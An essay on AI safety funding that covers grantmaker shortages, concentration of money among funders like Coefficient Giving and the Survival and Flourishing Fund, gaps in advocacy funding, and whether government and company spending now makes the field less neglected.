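Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund regrantor, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Extrapolating from an earlier count, he estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. He assumed there were 50 grantmakers, though he suspected there were more. That makes 28 workers per grantmaker, or fewer than three organisations if the average one has around ten people. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing grants to well-known groups should take less work than making new ones.

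A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb thought 1,400 was too low, but objected mainly to the comparison. Instead, cb would divide the number of people who could be doing safety work if somebody funded them by the number of grantmakers, because much of a grantmaker's job is bringing people into the field, and a count of current workers leaves those people out. Renewals can also take time, because grantmakers may help a group with its strategy, hiring or expansion plans. For example, cb mentioned a colleague who had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security.

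Abramovitch was not persuaded. He replied that nearly anyone might count as a potential safety worker, so the ratio of grantmakers to potential workers could justify any number of grantmakers. He also thought the ratio of grantmakers to actual workers must matter at some point, since a field with one grantmaker per worker would clearly have too many grantmakers. He added that if funders have more money than they can place, some grantmakers might do more good by leaving to carry out projects themselves.

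The decision to hire another grantmaker depends on what that grantmaker would add, so potential workers are the right people to count. But the count is useful only if it is limited to people who would do good work and would not otherwise get funding, and cb did not estimate how many there are. Abramovitch's ratio can be roughly measured, but it describes the field as it stands. At $200,000 a worker, for instance, 28 workers cost $5.6 million a year, so a grantmaker who directs $30 million must be bringing in new people, paying for several years at once or buying things like computing.

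Two other commenters compared AI safety with other fields, and neither comparison supports Abramovitch's argument. David T thought, without giving figures, that AI safety had rather few grantmakers per worker compared with fields such as space technology, where specialists assess 75-page applications. Jo pointed out that AI safety funders make many short grants to individuals, which take more of a grantmaker's time per worker than grants in a field such as global health.

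### More than 1,500 applicants

Muehlhauser said in his May post that Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. A month later, a commenter posted the rejection email from the same round, which covered work on biological as well as AI risks. According to the email, more than 1,500 people had applied. Several commenters concluded that the shortage wasn't real, or that Coefficient Giving had caused it by being too selective.

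Many people want the job, but as with the rejected proposals in open grant rounds, the number of applicants doesn't show how many would do it well. According to the email, successful candidates had usually been involved in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed original and well-reasoned projects, and written clearly about uncertainty and trade-offs in a short test. Mendel adds that the technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them prefer to stay in research. When he got his offer in 2024, no other candidate was still being considered.

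Seniority is less of a barrier than some people thought. Alexander had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed at least six years of experience, but both Hazell and Muehlhauser disagreed. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after university who had directed large sums within 18 months. One commenter said all four had been at Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser said the team could take on only so many such people before it needed more experienced managers. He gave managers' lack of time as one of several reasons for not hiring anyone below the team's hiring bar.

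Several readers replied that if millions of dollars really were going unspent, a slightly weaker hire must be better than none. Suppose a manager could move $50 million a year on her own and has to give a fifth of her time to a new hire. She would then move $10 million less, so the hire is worth having if he places more than that about as well as she would have. Muehlhauser expects at least three times that amount from a new grantmaker. Managers' time alone therefore seems a weak reason for leaving posts empty, unless weaker hires need much more supervision or make harmful grants. Mendel wrote that the technical team would probably lower its hiring bar slightly. The team feared that lowering it a lot would have diffuse and lasting bad effects, though he accepted that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

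Money could ease part of the shortage. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and they consider that work about as useful as working at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving won't match those offers, but in March 2026 it was considering raising pay. It might also find more evaluators by offering part-time roles. One commenter on Mendel's post suggested about ten people for Coefficient Giving to hire and found that many didn't want to give up their research but would be interested in regranting part-time. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, proposed letting people start by making very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who chose well.

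### When another grantmaker would help

In July 2026 Aaron Scher asked what would convince a grantmaking organisation that it had enough staff, since almost everyone thinks they need more capacity. He outlined four situations, which differed in how much money and how many strong applicants there were.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers decide who gets the money, which matters, but a few may be enough | Existing staff could accept a fairly low bar; more of them would help with the volume and with avoiding harmful projects |
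| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should perhaps do direct work or raise funds | Unclear: they could switch to direct work or try to create new projects |

Scher thought the situation was closest to one with plenty of money and few strong applicants. Some funders' accounts support him. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser wrote that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done, including policy work in neglected countries and software to stop people from stealing AI models. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its grants. But he wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start.

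Zvi Mowshowitz, however, found many strong applicants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Hazell saw plausible proposals waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue. Their accounts and Muehlhauser's can all be right if people are proposing many good projects of the kinds they already know how to run, but few that would fill the gaps Muehlhauser describes.

Whether people or money is scarcer also varies by country. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, describes talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had almost no way to earn a living at it. Independent safety work there has practically no money. China has hundreds of billionaires, but its charity law requires charities to accept government supervision and Communist Party leadership. This makes independent groups hard to fund, and hiring grantmakers in San Francisco would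 do little to change that.

If a funder has plenty of money and many strong applicants, hiring grantmakers helps until they have cleared the backlog, and the funder can get some of the same benefit by lowering its bar. Another commenter, Jay K, pointed out that this is harder than it sounds, because legal and administrative work grows roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. Some of the hires might then have to be lawyers or operations staff.

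When money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, someone who only reads applications adds very little. The case for hiring then depends on active grantmaking, which means seeking out or helping to start projects. Most of the extra time from Muehlhauser's hiring round was to go into that work or planning for it. Scher thought the key question in judging how much good more grantmakers would do was whether active grantmaking would succeed. He expected it to be very hard, like most field-building, and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it.

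### Whether funders can create good projects

Outside AI, funders have helped start many successful nonprofits. In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (2015), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes how the philanthropist Ed Scott helped create the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and how the Sandler Foundation helped found the news organisation ProPublica. He also skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major American think tanks and found that a funder had played a large part in starting five of them.

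Karnofsky was surprised, since he could think of few companies that investors had created this way. One of his tentative explanations was that a nonprofit can't prove its worth through early sales, so a founder may not bother to write a plan until a funder shows interest. Starting a nonprofit without a funder is also financially risky, with no prospect of getting rich.

His examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does, because he chose organisations that had already become prominent and left out attempts that failed. He concluded that funders should see creating an organisation as possible but "something of a last resort", because it takes much more work than supporting one that exists. Coefficient Giving now treats creating organisations as a priority, arguing that no one is doing some important work and that time may be short.

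Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its funding bar but became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated an organisation. He says such groups take much more staff time per dollar at first but can use more money later. Muehlhauser also reports strong success, often with founders from outside his team's usual contacts. Neither says how many attempts were made or how many failed, so it is hard to know what an additional grantmaker would achieve. If one person spends a year trying to start five organisations, and each success can use $10 million well, the year's work would create $20 million of good grants on average at a 40% success rate, but only $2.5 million at 5%.

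The most detailed example from AI safety is Theorem, the code-verification startup. Around the end of 2024, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal a $1 million grant, and they later founded Theorem. Both say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

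That is good evidence that a grantmaker changed what two people did. It doesn't show how much their company has made AI safer, since Mendel's evidence of success, a place at Y Combinator and a high valuation, mostly reflects investors' opinions. Gross had also approached the funder himself, and persuading an applicant to plan something bigger is probably easier than persuading a stranger to leave a job and carry out someone else's idea.

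Buhl, who had done some work for an incubator, raised that difficulty in the comments. He said it is hard to convey a vision to someone else, and to find someone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally good. His rule of thumb was that starting one organisation usually does more good than getting other people to start a couple. If he is right, some of the people Coefficient Giving wants as grantmakers should be founders instead.

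Founders are also scarce. Muehlhauser acknowledges this but thinks grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. If so, the shortage of founders is partly due to the shortage of grantmakers. More searching would help less if it mainly moved people out of other useful safety work, or if several funders pursued the same few candidates.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, its largest attempt to find founders. The project is an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching people directly and arranging pitch days with other organisations. It is especially interested in staff at the leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting something of their own.

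Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to launch and build an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Coefficient Giving will also consider $20 million to $200 million or more for an exceptional founding team or a group with a strong record. It will pay competitive salaries too, so lack of money should stop few good founders who apply. If Tailwind still attracts few of them, that will be evidence that founders are the scarce resource.

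An open call also takes less staff time than headhunting founders one by one. Because this was its first call for founders, Coefficient Giving didn't know how many people would respond. It planned to filter out proposals that seemed to be written by AI, didn't expect to answer every submission, and said it might close the call if too many arrived. It later wrote in a newsletter that the call was still open. Tailwind is less than three months old, too new for any organisation it funds to have a track record.

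Incubators, as well as grantmakers, can help founders get started. One incubator, Catalyze Impact, has introduced 11 new AI safety organisations, including Luthien, which builds tools for controlling AI systems that might misbehave, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. A funder can pay an incubator to do some of the searching and coaching, but the funder then needs someone to judge the incubator.

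Scher suggested the less direct alternative of putting more effort into ordinary field-building and letting the people it attracts come up with projects. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives the usual argument for this. Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into safety work for the rest of her career probably achieves more than he would by spending that time on safety work himself. This holds only if the friend stays in the field and was unlikely to join it anyway. One of Coefficient Giving's best-known successes fits this approach better than headhunting, because the students who started what became MATS had the idea themselves.

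## The view that the money is concentrated and misses important work

Some critics worry more about how few people decide where the money goes than about the total amount. When one funder supplies most of the money, a good project that it overlooks or dislikes may go unfunded, however much the funder gives to others.

### How concentrated the money is

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. It is 1 if a single funder provides all the money and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts. The table shows the index calculated from Manifund's figures for 2025 and its estimates for 2026.

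| Funder | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| All others, squared one by one | 5.7% | 0.001 | 12.9% | 0.004 |
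| **Index** | | **0.541** | | **0.330** |

Funding was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026 (1 divided by the index). Coefficient Giving more than doubled its giving between the two years, but all other funders together increased theirs more than fivefold, from about $157 million to $852 million.

Much of the fall in the index depends on the OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million figure is an estimate. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants from the relevant programme, which covers more than AI safety. Without the foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62% and the index 0.42.

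The table also groups funding by organisation, and one person can give through several. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34.10 million. Moving Moskovitz's part into Coefficient's row raises that row to 56% of the total and the index to 0.35. His share could be lower than 56%, because some of Coefficient's $1 billion may come from other donors it advises.

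Moskovitz's gifts through the fund make it less likely that good projects get overlooked, since different people evaluated the applications. But they offer no protection if he loses his money or changes his mind. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. A crash in AI shares could therefore force both donors to cut back in the same year, a risk the index doesn't measure.

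Individual organisations can depend more on one donor than the field as a whole does. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's own figure is more than $70 million over two years. If a group gets 80% of its budget from one donor and that donor leaves, its other donors have to give five times as much to keep the budget level.

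### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The 80% figure comes from Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. Late that year, he wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that this level of dependence was common among groups Good Ventures supported. He was at least as concerned about the groups it had recently stopped supporting.

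According to Todd, Good Ventures had withdrawn from four kinds of work. It had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and what he called "post-alignment" causes, such as the possible sentience of AI systems and the regulation of explosive economic growth. It had also stopped funding outreach to high-school students, and it no longer funded the rationality community, a loose movement concerned with clear thinking that includes the web forum LessWrong, its parent organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, and MIRI.

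Other work had missed out on funding for different reasons. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear to be under an American funder's influence. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire technical grantmakers, so technical nonprofits probably got too little money. It had also judged that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell below its funding bar.

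Todd guessed that many groups in these categories had been able to approach only donors who together held about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out more than $19 million in its 2024 round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but Todd thought large gaps remained.

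The two estimates are roughly consistent. If the next dollar to a kind of work is worth half as much each time spending on it doubles, and the excluded groups got a quarter of what open-minded donors would have given them, the next dollar to them would do four times as much good. Todd's range is lower, as one would expect if other donors had already moved some money towards the gaps. But both numbers are one evaluator's impressions, and he had worked mostly with applicants to a fund that attracts groups Good Ventures won't support.

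### Which gaps remain in 2026

Moskovitz himself has since funded several kinds of work that his foundation dropped. The table gives examples from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list, excluding extra sums from Tallinn that the fund lists separately.

| Recipient | Kind of work | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Rationality community | $178,000 | $3,011,000 |
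| Dovetail | Agent foundations | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-leaning think tank | $254,000 | $785,000 |
| Non-Trivial Ventures | High-school outreach | $181,000 | $94,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality community | $5,000 | 0 |

The first four recipients got $4.9 million from Moskovitz, about a sixth of what he gave in the round. These grants don't mean that Good Ventures has reopened those programmes. In October 2025, Coefficient still listed certain conservative policy groups as ones for other donors to fund. METR and the Center for AI Safety, two well-known groups that Todd had described as getting no recent money from Open Philanthropy, got grants from Tallinn alone in 2026.

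New funders have taken on other parts of Todd's list. The Astralis Foundation supports policy groups in Europe and Asia with money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant. Its grantees include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, one of the non-US groups Todd recommended. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, with no geographic focus. Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its main interests. Todd also thought Open Philanthropy underfunded technical nonprofits, which have since become one of Coefficient's fastest-growing areas.

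Todd also thought a large funder would easily miss small, new or urgent projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now has about 40 people, called speculators, who can each approve quick grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

Most kinds of work on Todd's 2024 list therefore had at least one substantial funder by late 2026, though not necessarily enough money. The difference in funding bars has probably narrowed, since money from outside Coefficient has grown faster than Coefficient's own. The clearest remaining gaps are in funding for partisan organisations, candidates and perhaps advocacy in general.

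### Whether funders prefer research to advocacy

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that had worked with congressional offices on legislation, estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that the field already had about a dozen good policy ideas but almost nobody to turn them into text that legislators could approve, or to build support for passing it.

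He thought the grantmakers' backgrounds were part of the explanation. By his count, the field's grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. Academic-style thinkers may find research easier to appreciate and may be friendly with the researchers. The teams also judged most governance proposals without formal written criteria, which he thought gave their preferences more influence.

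Both ratios depend heavily on how people are classified. For a related census of grantmakers' experience, he used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Such sources list a person's past jobs but are a poor guide to how that person would judge a plan to lobby a Senate committee. The teams are also small, so reclassifying a few people can change the ratio substantially. In a group of 20 split 16 to 4, reclassifying three of the 16 would reduce the ratio from four to less than two.

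Counting governance staff is no easier, because many people do both research and advocacy. An analyst might write a paper on chip exports and then spend a month briefing officials on it. If a field has 75 researchers and 25 advocates, but a third of the researchers spend most of their time with officials, counting that third as advocates would split the field evenly. The former director also had a personal stake in the question. He wrote that he had never found out what results donors expected from his group.

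Even an exact count of researchers and advocates wouldn't show the best ratio between them. If a dozen sound proposals are ready and lack only political support, another advocate would help more than another researcher. If the proposals would fail in practice, or if nobody yet knows how to verify that companies comply, more research could keep advocates from spending years on a bad law. The former director gave a good argument that ideas need people to promote them, but the ratios alone don't show that the existing ideas are good enough.

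Funders' policies are better evidence than their staff's biographies. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round describes confusing new eligibility rules, some of which were meant to keep the fund from supporting a large share of "advocacy" projects. The fund still recommended about $1.5 million in that round for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Moskovitz paid for about a third of that. PauseAI Global and its German branch together received 2.4% of the round's total, though other grantees may also do some advocacy.

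In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an organiser for the pause movement complains that effective altruists wouldn't come to protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. Many of these funders belong to that community, and a funder who waits for a campaign to show results before paying for it can make the same mistake. But protests would also be small if few people supported a pause, so the turnout can't show which side is right.

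### Why policy money is harder to replace

Officials who receive policy advice will ask who is behind it, whereas the results of an experiment are equally valid whoever paid for it. A conservative think tank may lose influence with Republicans if its largest donor is a prominent funder of Democrats, and a European institute may seem less independent if its money comes from California. For such groups, $1 million from the wrong donor may be worth much less than the same amount from another donor, or nothing.

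Funders have tried to guard against this kind of suspicion. Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI companies, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies their grantees recommend. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from political parties active in AI policy.

US law also limits what foundations can pay for. A private foundation can't contribute to a political campaign. It faces a tax penalty if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but it can give a charity general support, which the charity may choose to spend on lobbying within legal limits. If a foundation funds a 501(c)(4) group, the money can go only to charitable projects, so the group needs other donors for the rest of its work.

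A wealthy individual can make some of these gifts personally, but the law caps what each person may give directly to a candidate, so candidates still need many separate supporters. Moskovitz or Tallinn, who could cover the whole budget of a small research laboratory, could not legally replace a thousand donors to a congressional campaign.

These rules explain part of the imbalance between research and advocacy. Hiring grantmakers with political experience might help foundations choose better policy grants, but the legal limits on their spending would remain, so a field that gets most of its money from foundations would still lean towards research.

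### The case for one dominant funder

A large permanent funder can learn things that part-time evaluators can't. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, many of whom follow the same organisations for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time evaluators for its 2026 main round. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, most evaluators were new to the job, and nobody was responsible for following applicants from year to year. They often lacked information that professional grantmakers had, and they paid too little attention to how long an applicant's money would last or whether Good Ventures would have funded the applicant anyway.

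A dominant funder also has less reason to wait for someone else to pay. When several donors want to fund the same project, Lightcone Commons splits the cost in proportion to what each of them gives in the round. If one donor gives $30 million and another gives $10 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project they both want to fund. A single funder doesn't need such an arrangement, and its applicants fill in only one form.

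The third advantage of concentrated funding is that harmful projects, such as a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against regulation, are less likely to be funded. When any one of several funders can pay for a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the probability that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

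More funders also means that more good projects get funded. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 40% of the time, all five will reject it only 1% of the time. Given 20 good proposals and 10 harmful ones, a single funder would on average support 12 good projects and 1 harmful one. Five funders would together support about 19.8 good projects and 4.1 harmful ones, an increase of 7.8 good projects and 3.1 harmful ones. The extra funders are worth having unless the harm from a harmful project is more than about two and a half times the benefit of a good one.

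In practice, funders talk to one another and hire from the same circles, so their mistakes overlap, and adding a funder who thinks like the others has less effect, good or bad. The case for a single funder is strongest for work that could do lasting damage, such as political campaigns or research with dangerous uses. It is much weaker for an interpretability experiment whose worst likely outcome is an uninteresting paper. Funders can also warn one another about risky projects without letting one of them decide for the rest, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a version of this in 2026.

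### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The fund is the most established alternative to Coefficient, and for several years it was the natural place to seek funding for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't support. Its 2026 main round gave out more than twice the upper end of its advance estimate, but it also caused considerable trouble for applicants and evaluators.

A process designed to include many viewpoints can still concentrate money when its funders strongly prefer some of those viewpoints. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10–20 million through a main track with six evaluators, and $2–4 million through each of two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, with three evaluators apiece. The main track received $13.49 million, within the planned range, and fairness received $8.02 million. The fund attributes another $10.40 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender",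 apparently an average of the human ones. Almost half of the round's money went through the freedom track, on the recommendations of three people.

Evaluators had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 in 2025. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that the work took much longer than the promised 30 hours, that the software lost notes, and that some evaluators didn't understand the curves they drew to show how much good extra money would do. One evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond the first $1.7 million. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

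Someone who worked on the fund's software disputed parts of this in the comments, saying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, that the edit log showed four damaged notes, and that the speculators had approved more than $8 million in faster grants during April and May. But another evaluator from the same round agreed with all of the criticism. The critic also predicted that at least three of the other five main-track evaluators would report a negative experience overall. The critic still thought the fund did substantial good and probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget.

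A more serious dispute concerned who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30–35 proposals, but early messages to evaluators described this panel as able to approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication, for which the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

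Asking organisations in the same field gives the company expert advice, but it also lets established groups comment in confidence on possible competitors. The company tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but keeps each organisation's answers private. Five of the nine members haven't agreed to be named. Three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grants in the 2026 round.

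In September, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had also declined to handle some of the grants the evaluators recommended. On 3 October, three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. Lightcone Commons, whose parent company helped develop the fund's method, criticises funders in general for policing their grantees' reputations to get good publicity. The fund's defenders could answer that inflammatory grantees can damage the whole field, and that a careful funder should try to prevent this.

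The round is good evidence that a second large funding process can have serious problems, but it does little to support relying only on the first. The fund was handling many more applications with a new donor and new rules, and it still supported work that Good Ventures had avoided. Lightcone Commons is trying to fix some of the round's practical faults. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a four-question application that applicants can edit after submitting.

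The newer platform, Lightcone Commons, is only partly independent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund reports a tentative list of first-round donors from July, in which Tallinn was to give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million of a total of roughly $24 million. Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have both been evaluators for the platform and the fund; Alexander announced his role at the fund in *Open Thread 428*. Lightcone Commons also lets other donors bring their own evaluators, which could matter more to a group that the existing evaluators have already rejected.

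## The view that AI safety is no longer neglected

Donors call a problem neglected when it receives few resources relative to its size, and treat this as a sign that extra money would do a lot of good. Some people argue that AI safety is no longer neglected, because companies, governments and universities now fund so much safety work that counting only charitable gifts is misleading. Others, more concerned about harms such as bias, surveillance and job loss, think that catastrophic risk already gets too much attention from donors.

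### The case that society is already responding

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) criticised the common assumption that humanity would ignore the dangers of AI until it was too late. By late 2023, while AI was still relatively harmless, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit on the subject, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Barnett thought impressive language models had prompted this reaction, rather than any special push from effective altruists, so he expected it to grow as the models improved.

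He wanted donors to respond by working out which parts of the problem other people would leave unsolved, not by stopping their funding. For example, he gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He was more worried about value drift (the possibility that the values of future AI systems will change over the long run), which hardly anyone was working on.

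The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Financial Advisor's *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024) that the movement had died in May 2024, just as the actual work of making AI safer was beginning in earnest.

Another argument, from economics, is that some charitable spending only replaces what companies would have spent. A company has commercial reasons to do some safety work, because dangerous products bring lawsuits and regulation, and it will keep funding that work until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If a donor spends $5 million on a monitoring tool that the company would have paid for anyway, the company can spend that $5 million on something else, possibly a more powerful model. The donor would do better to fund work that no company wants, or work that makes companies and governments want more safety, such as gathering public evidence of a danger.

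Some of Barnett's evidence didn't last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noted that a G7 statement on AI that year didn't contain the word "safety". Government interest has since revived. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Barnett may be right about the long-term trend, but a research group that relies on government money could still close during a lull in government interest.

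### What counts as safety spending

Stephen McAleese has estimated the field's funding and, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, counted the people working in it. To estimate funding, he added up grants from the main funders' public databases, excluding grants from one fund to another. He included only research on risks from very advanced AI, not work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or the labour market. His figures begin with the estimate of about $9 million for 2017. For 2023, he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

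For companies, he estimated what their safety teams would cost as nonprofits. He multiplied a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. His estimate for the teams at four companies totaled about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

Funding for AI safety research at universities was harder to estimate. McAleese's figures ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related research he included. He settled on $11 million for 2023, of which $10 million came from a National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund.

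Companies and universities provided about a third of the field's money in 2023 by his central estimates, and about 60% by his highest estimates for both. People could therefore agree on how much philanthropists gave and still disagree about whether philanthropy was the main source of money.

The definition also affects Coefficient Giving's totals. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024, more than three times McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023. Its giving may have grown between the two years, but the 2024 total also includes security and field-building. The technical team's grants came to only $46 million (matching McAleese's figure by coincidence), which leaves about $122 million for everything else.

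Using the public database would produce a much larger error for 2026. On 1 November, Manifund found $286.9 million of grants listed for the year in Coefficient's two relevant funds, although Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion. Three grants missing from the database, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, are together worth more than $240 million.

Commitments can also exceed spending in a given year. Epoch AI's $68 million grant covers three years, so it pays for about $23 million of work a year, but a count of commitments includes the whole sum in 2026. When grants are growing quickly, the total of new commitments overstates what the field's organisations have to spend that year.

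Headcounts have similar problems. McAleese listed 25 full-time staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing transformative AI, which would reduce the 25 to about six.

### Money from companies, governments and universities

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the safety staff at the leading AI companies for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

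McAleese assumed that a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year. At that rate, 373 people would cost $224 million, seven times his estimate for 2023. The actual cost may be much higher, since AI companies now offer some researchers pay worth millions of dollars. At $3 million each, the total would be $1.1 billion. The $224 million figure is the better measure of neglectedness, because paying the same researcher five times as much doesn't produce five times as much research. But it includes only a modest amount for computing, which can be a large expense for a company's safety team.

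Britain is one of the largest government funders of AI safety. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its AI Security Institute had about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in public funding. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million that year.

In October, HM Treasury promised the British institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

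Under its plan, the British government will also spend £165 million on AI and biosecurity, which is harder to classify. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest will pay for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Much of this work would be useful in a natural epidemic, so someone counting AI safety spending could reasonably include all of the money, some of it or none.

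The UK institute's Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million, is hard to count for a different reason. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Canadian and Australian public bodies among its backers, along with Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Anyone who adds up government, company and charitable spending separately could count the project three times. It also isn't purely British spending, since its first 60 grants went to researchers in eight countries.

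The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have set up AI Forge, a programme for university research on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says that DARPA expects to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from about $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer.

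DARPA's AI Forge programme serves national security, but many alignment researchers would recognise its research as the kind they do. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that many important problems remain underexplored because solving them has no immediate commercial use, and DARPA's report on the programme (2026) calls the research underfunded. So at least one large new government funder agrees with the donors who say that the market leaves a gap.

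NVIDIA's gift of computing to UK research is worth $50 million a year. NVIDIA says most of it will go to the wider safety and security research community. Some is for three named groups, including an Oxford laboratory developing AI that learns and adapts alongside people and a University College London group working on new open-source AI designs. Some of that research may make AI more capable as well as safer.

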